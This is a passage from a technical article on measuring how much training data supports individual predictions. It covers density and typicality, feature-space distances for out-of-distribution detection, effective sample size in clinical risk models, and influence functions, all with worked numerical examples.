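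Typicality may not be the whole explanation either. In theory, Glow should place its training photographs in a shell about 55.4 ($\sqrt{3072}$) from the origin of its internal coordinates. Choi and colleagues found average distances between 42 and 54 for photographs, house numbers and faces. They then trained five models and scored each image by its average log density minus the variance of that log density across the models. This score does not test for typicality, but it detected house numbers better than distance from the shell did. The five models disagreed more about images from other datasets, which suggests that errors in the learned densities were part of the problem.

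Whether a sample counts as typical also depends on the statistic used to judge it. Li and colleagues point out that one could judge a sample from a high-dimensional Gaussian by its distance from the origin or by the average of its coordinates. The origin is very atypical by the first measure but typical by the second.

### Density depends on the coordinates

A more basic difficulty would remain even if someone knew the true density exactly. Suppose a variable $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 everywhere and every value has equal support. A colleague records $y=x^2$ instead. No information is lost, since anyone can recover $x$ by taking the square root. But squaring squeezes low values together and spreads high ones apart, so the density changes to

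$$f_Y(y)=\frac{f_X(x)}{|dy/dx|}=\frac{1}{2x}.$$

The case with $x=0.1$ now has a density of 5, and the case with $x=0.9$ has a density of 0.56. The first now looks nine times better supported than the second, although neither the cases nor the data have changed.

Le Lan and Dinh (2021) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that, with unlimited data, an anomaly detection method should give the same answer after any reversible change of the inputs' coordinates. Density-based methods don't meet this standard. For any continuous distribution that satisfies some mild conditions, some coordinates give every point the same density, and others reverse the ranking of points by density. With two or more variables, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of an ordinary point and an outlier while leaving the shape of the overall distribution unchanged. The typicality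 test has the same weakness because it uses the same densities.

These constructions are contrived, but milder versions are common. A laboratory might report a blood test on an ordinary or a logarithmic scale, and the patients with the lowest density could differ between the two. Switching from kilograms to pounds would not change how patients rank, because it multiplies every density by the same number. Kernel density worked in the materials study partly because the researchers had selected variables relevant to the property they wanted to predict. I think Le Lan and Dinh's result shows that the useful information comes largely from the choice of variables, and I don't see it as a reason to abandon density.

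The probability of a region does not depend on the coordinates. In the example, 10% of cases have $x$ below 0.1, and the same 10% have $y$ below 0.01. But using these probabilities requires choosing the regions, which again means deciding which cases count as similar.

A ratio of two densities also stays the same. Suppose that cases from some foreign source have density $q(x)=2x$. At $x=0.1$, the ratio of the familiar density to the foreign one is 1 / 0.2 = 5. In terms of $y$, the two densities are 5 and 1, and the ratio is still 5. This ratio is also what one needs to judge whether an input is foreign. By Bayes' rule,

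$$\frac{P(\text{foreign}\mid x)}{P(\text{familiar}\mid x)}=\frac{q(x)}{f(x)}\times\frac{P(\text{foreign})}{P(\text{familiar})}.$$

The familiar density $f$ is only one of the two densities in the ratio. Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar cases drawn from a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign cases from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar cases assigns the same density to −2 and 2, although foreign cases are far more common at 2. Ranking cases by the familiar density alone gives an AUROC of about 0.86, compared with 0.92 for the ratio.

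Specifying $q$ requires guessing what the foreign cases will look like. One ratio test that Wang and colleagues tried uses a general-purpose image compressor in place of $q$. With a network trained on CIFAR-10, the test detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.16 for density alone. With a network trained on a small version of ImageNet, its AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 images was only 0.39, which is worse than random guessing.

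### Distances in feature space

An image classifier's feature space provides another set of coordinates. Researchers usually take the few hundred or few thousand numbers, called features, from the last layer before the output. The classifier calculates its class probabilities from these numbers alone.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features $z$ are from the average features $\mu_c$ of the nearest class:

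$$D(z)=\min_c\sqrt{(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)}.$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much the training features vary around their class averages and how they vary together. Dividing by it measures each difference relative to the usual variation. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, an image that differs from its class average by 5 on just the first feature has a distance of 5, while one that differs by 5 on just the second has a distance of 0.5.

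This distance is a close relative of the leverage that chemists use. It treats each class as a cloud around a centre, so it too can be small where there are no training images. The nearest-neighbour distance avoids this problem. It is the distance $r_k$ from the image's features to those of the $k$-th closest training image, and it corresponds to a rough density estimate,

$$\hat f(z)\approx\frac{k}{n\,V_p\,r_k^{\,p}},$$

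where $V_p$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $p$ dimensions. The price is that the user must keep the features of the training images and search through them for every new case.

### Foreign inputs and unfamiliar features

Researchers mostly judge these distances by how well they separate familiar images from foreign ones. Li and colleagues argue that this test requires detecting whether an input comes from a different distribution, which feature distances can't do. They show only whether the input produces features unlike those from training.

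The earlier network that couldn't separate dogs from cats is the simplest example. It labelled 95% of new images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks correctly, but its training didn't require it to learn what sets dogs apart. If two images have the same features, no distance formula can separate them.

To find out how common this is in larger networks, Li and colleagues took four classifiers trained on ImageNet and three collections of foreign images. For each combination of classifier and collection, they trained a simple "oracle" classifier to tell familiar from foreign images using the features alone, then tested it on new images from the same two sources. Real detectors aren't trained on the foreign images they have to detect, so the oracle's accuracy shows roughly how well the features can separate the two kinds of image. On the harder collections, even the oracle made a substantial number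 of errors. Li and colleagues call these errors irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because their oracle could only draw a flat boundary through feature space and a more flexible one might have done better.

Real detectors performed much worse than the oracle, and irrelevant features explain much of the gap. The researchers used both familiar and foreign images to find the features' main directions of variation, then tried keeping only the top 32, 64, 128 or 256. The best choice for each task raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. This method is impractical because it requires the foreign images in advance. The directions that helped with one foreign collection made detection worse for the others, so no single selection works well for all of them.

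Larger networks reduce this "irreducible" error, but slowly. A very large vision model trained on internet images still had more than 5% irreducible error on the hardest collection. Describing the familiar data more accurately can even make detection worse. As Li and colleagues worsened the fit of the Gaussian clouds used to compute the Mahalanobis distance, by replacing the measured variation with equal variation in every direction, detection of one foreign collection steadily improved.

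They advise first deciding whether detection is the goal. A hospital that buys a new scanner would usually prefer a classifier that still works on the new images to one that rejects them. The two aims can conflict. Training a network to be uncertain about a collection of outside images improved its detection of most new classes but reduced its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%.

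To detect foreign inputs, Li and colleagues suggest directly estimating the probability that an input is foreign, for example by adding an "anything else" class. This works only if the developers can collect examples of the foreign inputs the system will receive. In one experiment, a network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then put bottles and cans in that class, but often failed to put hamsters and mice there. Li and colleagues also recommend training on many classes first, so that the network learns a wider range of features.

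Other researchers have continued to refine the distances. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), for instance, moves extreme training features towards the centre, where most of the others lie, and reports better detection on the standard ImageNet and CIFAR-10 tests. This may well make the distances less sensitive to a few odd training images. But the objection still applies, because adjusting the features of cats won't separate them from dogs if the network gives both the same features.

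### Which features a warning about support needs

Someone who wants to know how much training data supports a prediction has less need to detect every foreign input. Suppose a new hospital prints its logo in the corner of each X-ray, and a classifier has learned to ignore the corners. A detector of foreign images ought to flag these X-rays because they come from a different source. But the logo doesn't affect the classifier's features, and if the lungs look like thousands of others in the training data, the prediction has plenty of support. The logo therefore doesn't affect feature distance either, which is an advantage for this purpose.

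By the same reasoning, feature distance may still include differences that don't affect the prediction. A network with 512 features and three classes typically calculates its probabilities from two weighted sums of those features. An image can therefore be far from all the training images in the other 510 directions without any effect on the output. Such an image might still deserve a warning because its features are unusual, but the distance alone doesn't show that the prediction is fragile.

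The argument depends on the classifier having learned the right features. Choi and colleagues imagine a classifier that solves its training task perfectly by looking only at the first pixel of each image. Any picture with a familiar first pixel would seem well supported, whatever the rest of it showed. The dogs with cat-like features are a less extreme case. Catching such errors requires features from outside the classifier, such as those of a network trained on a much wider range of images. Those features would also pick up a larger number of harmless differences, quite possibly including the logo.

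## Effective sample size: how many similar cases a prediction is worth

In 2023, Thomassen and colleagues proposed effective sample size, the number of similar patients whose average observed outcome would be as precise as the prediction. It measures how sensitive a prediction is to which sample the developers happened to collect. Distance and density don't measure this sensitivity because it also depends on the model, and they only describe where a case lies relative to the training data.

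The definition leads to a simple ratio. Suppose someone observed $N_*$ patients whose characteristics $x$ all matched those of a new patient. Their average outcome would have a variance of $\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid x)/N_*$, where $\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid x)$ measures how much outcomes vary among such patients. The prediction $\hat p$ has a variance too, which is how much it would vary if the developers kept drawing new training samples of the same size and refitting the model. Setting the two variances equal gives

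$$N_*=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid x)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}.$$

For a yes-or-no outcome with risk $p$, the numerator is $p(1-p)$. Ruth and Nadia both have a predicted risk of 12%, so the numerator for both is 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.106. If Ruth's prediction has a standard deviation of half a percentage point across training samples, her effective sample size is 0.106 / 0.005², or about 4,200. If Nadia's prediction has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, her effective sample size is about 11. That is more than the three records like hers, because the model also learns from other patients how age and blood pressure affect the risk.

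The formula can also convert an ordinary uncertainty interval into an effective sample size. For the brain injury calculator that Riley and colleagues describe, the 95% interval around the predicted risk of 59% is about 22 percentage points wide. The standard deviation is therefore about 5.5 points, which gives an effective sample size of about 80 patients.

### Leverage with a new unit

In linear regression, the variance of a new prediction is $\sigma^2x^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}x$. Here $X$ is the table of training values with one row per case, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of outcomes around the fitted line. The numerator of the ratio is also $\sigma^2$, so it cancels:

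$$N_*=\frac{1}{x^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}x}.$$

The denominator is the leverage that chemists use to define a model's applicability domain. With a single predictor, leverage is $(1+z^2)/n$, where $n$ is the number of training cases and $z$ is the number of standard deviations between the new case and the average one. The effective sample size is then

$$N_*=\frac{n}{1+z^2}.$$

With 100 training cases, a prediction for an average case has an effective sample size of 100. The effective sample size falls to 50 for a case one standard deviation from the average, and to 10 for a case three standard deviations away.

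The leverages of the training cases always add up to the number of parameters in the model. With 100 cases, the average leverage is 0.02 for a model with two parameters and 0.1 for a model with ten, which correspond to effective sample sizes of 50 and 10. Each added variable raises the average leverage, and a rare yes-or-no variable raises it most for the few cases that have the rare value. When Thomassen and colleagues fitted a linear regression on age and shock to their 1,214 heart-attack patients, the 28 patients in shock had effective sample sizes between 25.2 and 28.0.

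### Weighted averages

Many models predict by averaging the outcomes of training cases, with more weight on some than on others. If the weights $w_i$ add up to 1 and the outcomes are independent with the same variance $\sigma^2$, the prediction $\sum_i w_iY_i$ has a variance of $\sigma^2\sum_i w_i^2$, so

$$N_*=\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

With $k$ equal weights of $1/k$, the effective sample size is $k$. If one case has half the weight and ten others share the rest equally, the sum of squares is 0.5² + 10 × 0.05² = 0.275. The effective sample size is then 1/0.275, or about 3.6, although the prediction uses eleven cases. The same calculation applies to linear regression, because its predictions are also weighted sums of the training outcomes. Some of these weights can be negative, and their squares add up to the leverage.

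A model that averages the ten nearest neighbours has an effective sample size of 10 for every patient, even one who is very different from all ten. Effective sample size describes how precise the average is, on the assumption that the cases in it are relevant.

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2024) explore a similar connection between ensembles of decision trees and classical weighted averages. In a random forest, a training case gets more weight the more often it ends up in the same final group as the new case. But the training outcomes also help determine the groups, so a different training set would change the weights. The formula doesn't account for this, so it tends to understate how much a forest's predictions would vary from one training set to another.

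### Estimating the variance for other models

Most models have no formula for the variance of a prediction, and collecting many new samples of patients to measure it is impractical. The bootstrap imitates those samples using the training data. In the ordinary version, a program draws patients at random from the training data, putting each one back before the next draw, until it has a set of the original size. Some patients appear several times and others not at all. The program then repeats the entire development process on this set, including any selection of variables, and predicts the new patient's risk. After at least 200 rounds, the variance of these predictions estimates $\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)$.

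The parametric bootstrap assumes the fitted model is correct. It keeps each patient's characteristics but simulates new outcomes from the model, so a patient with a predicted risk of 12% would die in about 12% of the simulated data sets.

Hospitals rarely have the training data or the time to refit a model 200 times for each patient. *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions* (Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues, 2025) therefore suggests that developers save the 200 bootstrap models and supply them alongside the main model. Influence functions can estimate the variance without refitting.

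Developers of neural networks often train several copies of a network with different random seeds, which determine its starting values and the order in which it processes the data. The disagreement among the copies then serves as the measure of uncertainty. If $D$ is the training sample and $s$ is the seed, the total variance has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)=\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb E_s[\hat p\mid D]\big)+\mathbb E_D\big(\mathrm{Var}_s[\hat p\mid D]\big).$$

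Copies of a model trained on the same data show only how much a prediction varies with the random seed. They can all agree on a prediction that training on a new sample of patients would change.

A Bayesian model needs only one fit. It starts with a prior distribution, which describes plausible parameter values, and the data update this to a posterior distribution. The spread of the posterior gives a range of risks for each patient. In *Progression to the mean*, Sadatsafavi and Riley (2026) approximate the posterior with a bell curve, so that developers can publish a model as a list of coefficients and a matrix of their uncertainties. Their example uses a logistic regression fitted to 500 patients, 27 of whom died, to predict the risk of death for a 61-year-old with a heart attack. With a prior that favours no particular values, the predicted risk is 3.2%, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to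 8.5%.

Informative priors add precision that doesn't come from the training data. Gaussian processes show this clearly. These are Bayesian models in which the expected outcomes of two cases are correlated, and the correlation fades with the distance between them. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance of a prediction before the model has any data. After $m$ observations of cases identical to the new one, and none elsewhere, the variance is $1/(1/\tau^2+m/\sigma^2)$, so

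$$N_*=m+\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}.$$

If $\sigma^2$ is four times $\tau^2$, the prior is worth four cases, and ten observations bring the total to 14. For a new case far from all the data, the total falls back to four. The training support is the total minus those four, which come from the prior and not from data. Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes*, argue that the worth of a prior should always add to the number of observations in this way, and show that earlier methods of calculating it don't do this for some more complex models.

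Like a neighbour count, a Gaussian process gives a smaller effective sample size when the training cases are farther from the case being predicted. Both also depend on how similarity is defined. For a Gaussian process, this means choosing, or estimating from the data, how quickly the correlation fades with distance and which variables affect it.

### Five models of the same patients

In their 2025 study, Thomassen and colleagues calculated effective sample sizes for five kinds of model. They trained each model on the same 23,034 heart-attack patients from the United States, with the same 15 candidate predictors, and tested its accuracy on 17,796 patients from elsewhere. The five included the elastic net, a logistic regression that pulls the estimated effects towards zero, and XGBoost, which builds many decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it.

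The models were almost equally good at ranking the test patients. Their c-statistics, which are the same as AUROCs for a yes-or-no outcome, were 0.83 for logistic regression and 0.82 for the other four. Their effective sample sizes, which the researchers calculated for the training patients with the parametric bootstrap, were very different:

| Model | Median | Lowest | Highest | Ordinary bootstrap estimates in simulations |
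|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Logistic regression | 2,532 | 12 | 63,125 | Accurate |
| Elastic net | 1,930 | 59 | 6,299 | Close to accurate |
| XGBoost | 353 | 3 | 2,595 | Somewhat too high |
| Neural network | 193 | 2 | 942 | Too low |
| Random forest | 4 | 1 | 1,643 | Much too high |

The last column comes from simulations in which the researchers generated the outcomes themselves, so they could refit each model to many new data sets and measure the true variance of its predictions. The comparison of all five models used 2,812 patients, 900 of whom had died. The parametric bootstrap was more accurate overall, which is why the researchers used it for the main results. But it had an advantage because the simulated outcomes came from a model of the same kind as the one under test. The researchers also tuned each model once and kept its settings fixed, so the simulations left out any instability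 from tuning.

Even with logistic regression, at least one patient in a data set of more than 23,000 had an effective sample size of 12. Thomassen and colleagues (2023) compared logistic regressions with 7 and 15 predictors, using the same American patients. Five patients had effective sample sizes below 30 in the smaller model, compared with 16 in the larger one.

### Why the number can exceed the whole data set

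The highest value for logistic regression, 63,125, is almost three times the number of patients in the data. Logistic regression first calculates a score $\eta$, which can be any number, and then converts it into a risk with $p=1/(1+e^{-\eta})$. The slope of this curve is $p(1-p)$. If the score has a variance of $v$, the risk therefore has a variance of about $v[p(1-p)]^2$, and

$$N_*\approx\frac{p(1-p)}{v\,[p(1-p)]^2}=\frac{1}{v\,p(1-p)}.$$

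For the 61-year-old in Sadatsafavi and Riley's example, $v$ is about 0.29, so the prediction of 3.2% is worth about 110 of the 500 patients. The effective sample size can grow without limit as the risk approaches zero, because $p(1-p)$ also approaches zero. With $v=0.04$, the effective sample size is 100 at a risk of 50%, about 2,500 at 1%, and about 25,000 at 0.1%.

These large values are correct in a narrow sense. With $v=0.04$ and a risk of 0.1%, the standard deviation of the prediction is only 0.02 percentage points. A direct count would need about 25,000 patients, 25 of whom died, to be that precise. The model reaches this precision with fewer patients by extending a trend estimated mainly from patients at higher risk.

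The score's variance increases as a patient gets further from the average, but only with the square of the distance, while $p(1-p)$ shrinks exponentially. Moving away from the data can therefore lower the effective sample size at first and then raise it. Among the 1,214 patients in the 2023 study, some of the youngest had effective sample sizes above 1,214, higher than those of patients near the average age. This is a serious drawback for a warning system, because an unusual patient can get a more reassuring number than a typical one.

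### When the model is wrong

Thomassen and colleagues' definition assumes that the model is correct. In the taxi example, suppose there are 1,000 training rides, spread evenly between 0 and 30 km, and that fares vary a little with traffic. For a ride of 90 km, $z^2$ is 75, so the prediction is worth 1,000 / 76, or about 13 rides, whereas a count of nearby rides would be zero. That figure of 13 is justified if the straight line continues to 90 km, but worthless if long journeys have a special tariff.

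Combinations of traits raise the same problem. Suppose a hospital predicts the length of patients' stays from two conditions, A and B. Its data contain 400 patients with neither condition, 300 with only A, 300 with only B, and none with both. A linear regression without an interaction term assumes that the effects of A and B simply add up, so its prediction for a patient with both is the average stay for A, plus the average for B, minus the average for neither. The effective sample size is

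$$N_*=\frac{1}{\frac{1}{300}+\frac{1}{300}+\frac{1}{400}}\approx109.$$

The model's effective sample size for a patient with both conditions A and B is 109 similar patients, but the data include no one with both. If the average stay is 5 days with neither condition, 7 with only A and 8 with only B, the model predicts 10 days for a patient with both. The true average could be 20 if each condition makes the other worse, and there would be no way to tell from the data.

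Now suppose the hospital adds three patients with both conditions. The effective sample size for that combination rises to 112 in the model without an interaction, because the other 1,000 patients also contribute to the prediction. In a model with an interaction, it is just 3, because only the new patients contribute. Nadia's effective sample size similarly depends on whether the model allows her clotting disorder to change the effects of age and pregnancy.

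More data won't correct the wrong kind of model. Sadatsafavi and Riley explain that as data accumulate, its parameters approach "pseudo-true" values, which give the best fit that kind of model can achieve. The posterior narrows around the predictions from those values, even if they are far from the real risks. In their simulations, the 95% intervals contained the target risk 92% to 96% of the time on average. But for the wrong models, the target was the pseudo-true risk, so these figures don't show that the intervals contained the patients' real risks.

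Testing a model on new patients can reveal errors of this kind. Riley and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts breast cancer recurrence. Among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, the 95% interval for the observed risk was about 25% to 45%. A large effective sample size would not have indicated this error, because it is calculated entirely from the training data and the model.

Choosing a model for its large effective sample sizes would also be a mistake. A model that predicts the overall death rate of 7% for all 23,034 American patients would have an effective sample size of 23,034 for each of them, but could not distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones. Leaving shock out of a model raises the effective sample size for patients in shock, but removes one of the best predictors of death.

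### Thin data or an unstable method

The random forest had a median effective sample size of 4, while logistic regression had a median of 2,532 with the same patients and variables, so a lack of data can't be the only reason for the forest's low figure. A forest makes fewer assumptions, so it learns less about one patient from others who are unlike them. That can be justified in some problems, but here the two models ranked new patients about equally well, so the forest's flexibility brought no obvious benefit.

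The figure of 4 probably also exaggerates how unstable the forest would be for new patients. The researchers calculated it for patients in the training data, and a patient's own outcome can have a large weight in the forest's prediction for them. If that weight is one half, the sum of squared weights is at least 0.25, so the effective sample size can't be more than 4. A new patient's outcome isn't in the training data, so it can't have this effect.

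Barreñada, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) studied a closely related effect in *Understanding overfitting in random forest for probability estimation*. They found that forests learn local peaks of probability, which often give a nearly perfect AUROC on the training data but do little harm on test data. In the heart-attack study, the forest ranked new patients almost as well as logistic regression did, which also makes an effective sample size of 4 for those patients hard to believe. At a risk of 7%, an effective sample size of 4 would mean a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, compared with half a point for 2,532. Predictions that noisy would be unlikely to rank new patients so well.

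Thomassen and colleagues doubted in 2023 whether effective sample sizes from different models are comparable, and the forest's results support that doubt. Comparing patients within one model is safer. A patient with a value of 12 clearly deserves attention in a model where the median is 2,532, but a value of 4 is typical in the forest.

A fixed minimum has the same problem. Barreñada and colleagues suggest that a model might withhold predictions worth fewer than 10 patients. For the 23,034 training patients, this rule would reject none of the logistic regression's predictions but more than three quarters of the forest's. A value of 10 also doesn't guarantee much precision, since a predicted risk of 10% would have a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Steyerberg (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Patient-level Predictions*, still lists the minimum of 10 as a question for further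 research. He also says that more complicated models need larger samples.

Instability checks use the full range of the same bootstrap predictions. In *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023) fitted the same kind of penalised logistic regression to 40,830 heart-attack patients and to a random 500 of them. The usual measure, the c-statistic, was slightly higher for the worse model, at 0.82 with the small sample and 0.80 with the large one. For a patient with a predicted risk of 20%, the bootstrap predictions ranged from about 15% to 25% with the large sample and from about 0% to 80% with the small one. Only the amount of data differed, so the instability came from having too few patients.

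These checks can also show whether a different sample would change a decision. With a treatment threshold of 10% risk, some patients with a predicted risk of 20% had a 15 to 20% chance of falling below the threshold in another model from the small sample. Effective sample size doesn't show this, because it doesn't depend on where the threshold is. Both measures can be too optimistic if the training sample is small and unrepresentative, because the bootstrap can only resample the patients in that sample or simulate similar ones.

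Changing the random seed while keeping the data fixed helps separate the two explanations. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, retrained several models 100 times on simulated data. When each retraining used a new sample of 500 records, the middle 95% of predictions for people whose true risk was between 40% and 50% spanned 26 points for logistic regression and 49 for a neural network with two hidden layers. When only the seed changed, the logistic regression's predictions stayed the same, but the network's still spanned 14 points.

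In these figures, the spread from changing the seed is little more than a quarter of the spread from changing the sample, so the seed accounts for less than a tenth of the variance, although Miller and Blume describe the two effects as comparable. Averaging many copies of the network trained with different seeds would therefore leave most of the instability. Increasing the sample to 5,000 records reduced the spread from new samples to 8 points for logistic regression and 15 for the network. The models had similar average accuracy, but the network evidently needed more data to be equally stable.

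Developers can also make predictions steadier without collecting more data. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) proposes building the bootstrap into training to do this. Such a method could raise a patient's effective sample size without adding similar patients. The increase would be worthwhile if the predictions also remained accurate for rare patients, which developers would have to test separately.

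Effective sample size and ordinary instability checks do not account for the choices developers make before fitting a model. In the ovarian tumour experiment by Barreñada and colleagues, when the training sample grew from 400 to 10,000 records, the spread caused by redrawing the sample fell from 22 points to 4, which implies effective sample sizes roughly 25 times larger. But the spread from all sources together fell only from 46 points to 39.

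## Influence functions and the effect of removing training examples

Effective sample size sums up the data behind a prediction in one number, but it doesn't identify the records that produced the prediction. To find out what a particular record contributed, developers could delete it, train the model again and compare the two predictions. The difference is the record's leave-one-out effect. If $\hat f(x)$ is the prediction for a case $x$, and $\hat f_{-i}(x)$ is the prediction after retraining without record $i$, the effect is

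$$\hat f_{-i}(x)-\hat f(x).$$

Calculating the effect of removing each patient from a data set of 1,214 means training 1,214 more models. That is feasible for a logistic regression but not for a large neural network with millions of training examples. Influence functions estimate all the effects from the derivatives of one trained model, without retraining. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s to study how far single observations can shift an estimate. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to modern machine learning.

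### Deriving the influence function

Training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss,

$$R(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(z_i,\theta),$$

where $L(z_i,\theta)$ measures how badly a model with those parameters fits record $z_i$. The derivation assumes that $R$ is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, $\hat\theta$. It then follows a small change in one record's weight through to the prediction:

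1. Give record $z_i$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$, so that training minimises $R(\theta)+\epsilon L(z_i,\theta)$. Setting $\epsilon=-1/n$ deletes the record.
2. Find out how the lowest point moves. The slope there is zero, so $\nabla R(\theta)+\epsilon\nabla L(z_i,\theta)=0$. Differentiating this equation with respect to $\epsilon$, at $\epsilon=0$, gives

$$H\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}+\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta),$$

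where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$.

3. Multiply by $\nabla f(x,\hat\theta)$, the rate at which the prediction for $x$ changes with each parameter.
4. Multiply by $-1/n$ to go from a small change in weight to a deletion. The estimated effect of deleting record $i$ is then

$$\Delta_i=\frac1n\,\nabla f(x,\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta).$$

The factor $\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta)$ measures how strongly the record pulls on the parameters. It is large if the model fits the record badly and zero if the fit is perfect. The Hessian measures how steeply the average loss rises when the parameters move. If many records constrain a parameter, the loss rises steeply and deleting one record can't move the parameter far. Koh and Liang therefore interpret the inverse Hessian as a measure of the other training points' "resistance" to the deletion.

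An average is the simplest case. Suppose four patients stayed in hospital for 2, 4, 6 and 12 days, and the model predicts the mean, 6 days, for everyone. With the loss $\tfrac12(y-\theta)^2$, the pull of a record is $\theta-y_i$ and the Hessian is 1, so

$$\Delta_i=\frac{\bar y-y_i}{n}.$$

For the 12-day patient, the estimate is (6 − 12)/4 = −1.5 days. Actually deleting that patient lowers the mean to 4, a change of −2. The exact formula has $n-1$ in place of $n$, which matters with four patients but hardly at all with a thousand. Deleting the 6-day patient leaves the mean unchanged, and the estimate is also zero.

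The approximation can be much worse when one record dominates. Suppose a taxi company charges only by distance, and a model estimates the rate per kilometre from three rides of 1 km that cost €2 each and one ride of 10 km that cost €30. Least squares gives a rate of €2.97, so the model predicts €29.71 for another 10 km ride. Without the long ride, the rate is €2 and the prediction drops by €9.71. The influence function estimates a drop of only €0.28, because the long ride pulls the fitted line so close to itself that its error, and therefore its gradient, is tiny. In linear regression, the true effect is the estimate divided by one minus the record's leverage. The long ride's leverage is 0.97, so the estimate is too small by a factor of 34. Influence functions can thus miss a prediction's dependence on a single record, which is the most important case to detect when warning about thin support.

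Such extreme leverage is rare when a simple model is trained on a large data set. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on 55,000 images of handwritten digits, chose a misclassified test image and deleted each of the 500 most influential training images in turn. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual ones. Koh and Liang also found that a training image's influence on a prediction is different from its pixel similarity to the test image. For example, an unusual training image of a 7 can make the model less confident that another image is a 7.

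For a network with a million parameters, the Hessian has a trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid writing it out by approximating $H^{-1}\nabla f$ with repeated Hessian-vector products, which a program can compute without forming the full matrix. They compute this approximation once per prediction, then combine it with the gradient of each training record.

### Why small scores can mean strong support or none

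Suppose a thousand training documents state the capital of a country. Deleting one of them hardly changes a language model's answer. If no document names the mayor of a village, deleting any single document hardly changes the model's guess about the mayor either. The influence scores are near zero in both cases. If exactly one document names the mayor and the model has learned the name from it, deleting that document can change the model's answer substantially.

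The largest influence score is therefore a poor measure of support. It can be small with no relevant examples, large with one, and small again with a thousand. A single dominant example is still a useful sign that a prediction has little support, but the absence of one doesn't mean support is good.

Adding up the influence scores doesn't show how much relevant data a prediction rests on. Ruth's predicted 12% risk of death rests on 4,000 similar records, 480 of them deaths. If the model averages their outcomes, deleting one death lowers the risk by about 0.022 percentage points, and deleting one survivor raises it by about 0.003. The 480 decreases and 3,520 increases sum to zero. This always happens when the model minimizes the average loss, because the gradients of the records' losses then sum to zero.

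### Squaring and adding the scores

Squares don't cancel. The infinitesimal jackknife estimates the variance of a prediction by adding the squared influence scores:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}\big(\hat f(x)\big)\approx\sum_{i=1}^n\Delta_i^2.$$

The ordinary jackknife deletes each record in turn, and the infinitesimal version replaces the deletions with derivatives. In a bootstrap sample, each record appears once on average, with a variance of about 1, so its weight changes at random by roughly one record. These changes are nearly independent, so the variance of the prediction is roughly the sum of the variances they each cause.

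For a mean, the sum is

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{(y_i-\bar y)^2}{n^2}=\frac{s^2}{n},$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the outcomes. Dividing $s^2$ by this gives an effective sample size of exactly $n$. In Ruth's case the sum is 480 × 0.00022² + 3,520 × 0.00003² = 0.0000264. Dividing 0.12 × 0.88 by that number gives 4,000. No single score reveals much about her support, but together they recover the number of records.

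The calculation can fail for very small groups. If a model averages the outcomes of three patients and all three survived, every score is zero and so is the estimated variance, as if the prediction were certain. The formula estimates variance only from these three outcomes, and because they are identical, they provide no evidence about how much outcomes vary.

### The resampling score

Schulam and Saria turned the same idea into a warning score in *Can You Trust This Prediction?*. Their method, resampling uncertainty estimation, imitates the bootstrap without retraining the model. The program first calculates how each record's weight affects the parameters. It then draws a bootstrap sample, counts how often each record appears in it, and shifts the parameters accordingly:

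$$\theta^*=\hat\theta-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (w_i-1)\,H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta),$$

where $w_i$ is the count for record $i$. After many draws, the spread of the resulting predictions is the score. In the hospital example, a draw might contain the 12-day patient twice, omit the 2-day patient and include the other two once. The formula moves the mean from 6 to 8.5, which is also the true mean of that sample. For more complex models the shift is an approximation.

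As the data set grows, the squared score approaches the sum of squared influences. It also has the form

$$\sum_{i=1}^n r_i^2\,k(x,x_i),$$

where $r_i$ is the model's error on training record $i$, and $k$ measures how strongly that record and the new case involve the same parameters. Large errors on related records therefore raise the score. Leverage takes no account of where in the data the errors are large. Statisticians know this formula as the sandwich estimator, and it can describe the variance correctly even when the model has the wrong form. It can't detect the bias that the wrong form causes.

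Schulam and Saria tested the score on eight standard regression data sets, using small neural networks and 20 random splits of each. They compared it with kernel density, a simplified version that ignores curvature, and the Laplace approximation, which calculates uncertainty from the Hessian alone. Their score was better at detecting large errors for most data sets and most definitions of "large". But on the power plant data, every method had an AUROC below 0.56, hardly better than guessing. Networks whose training included an estimate of uncertainty also gave better predictive distributions on most data sets.

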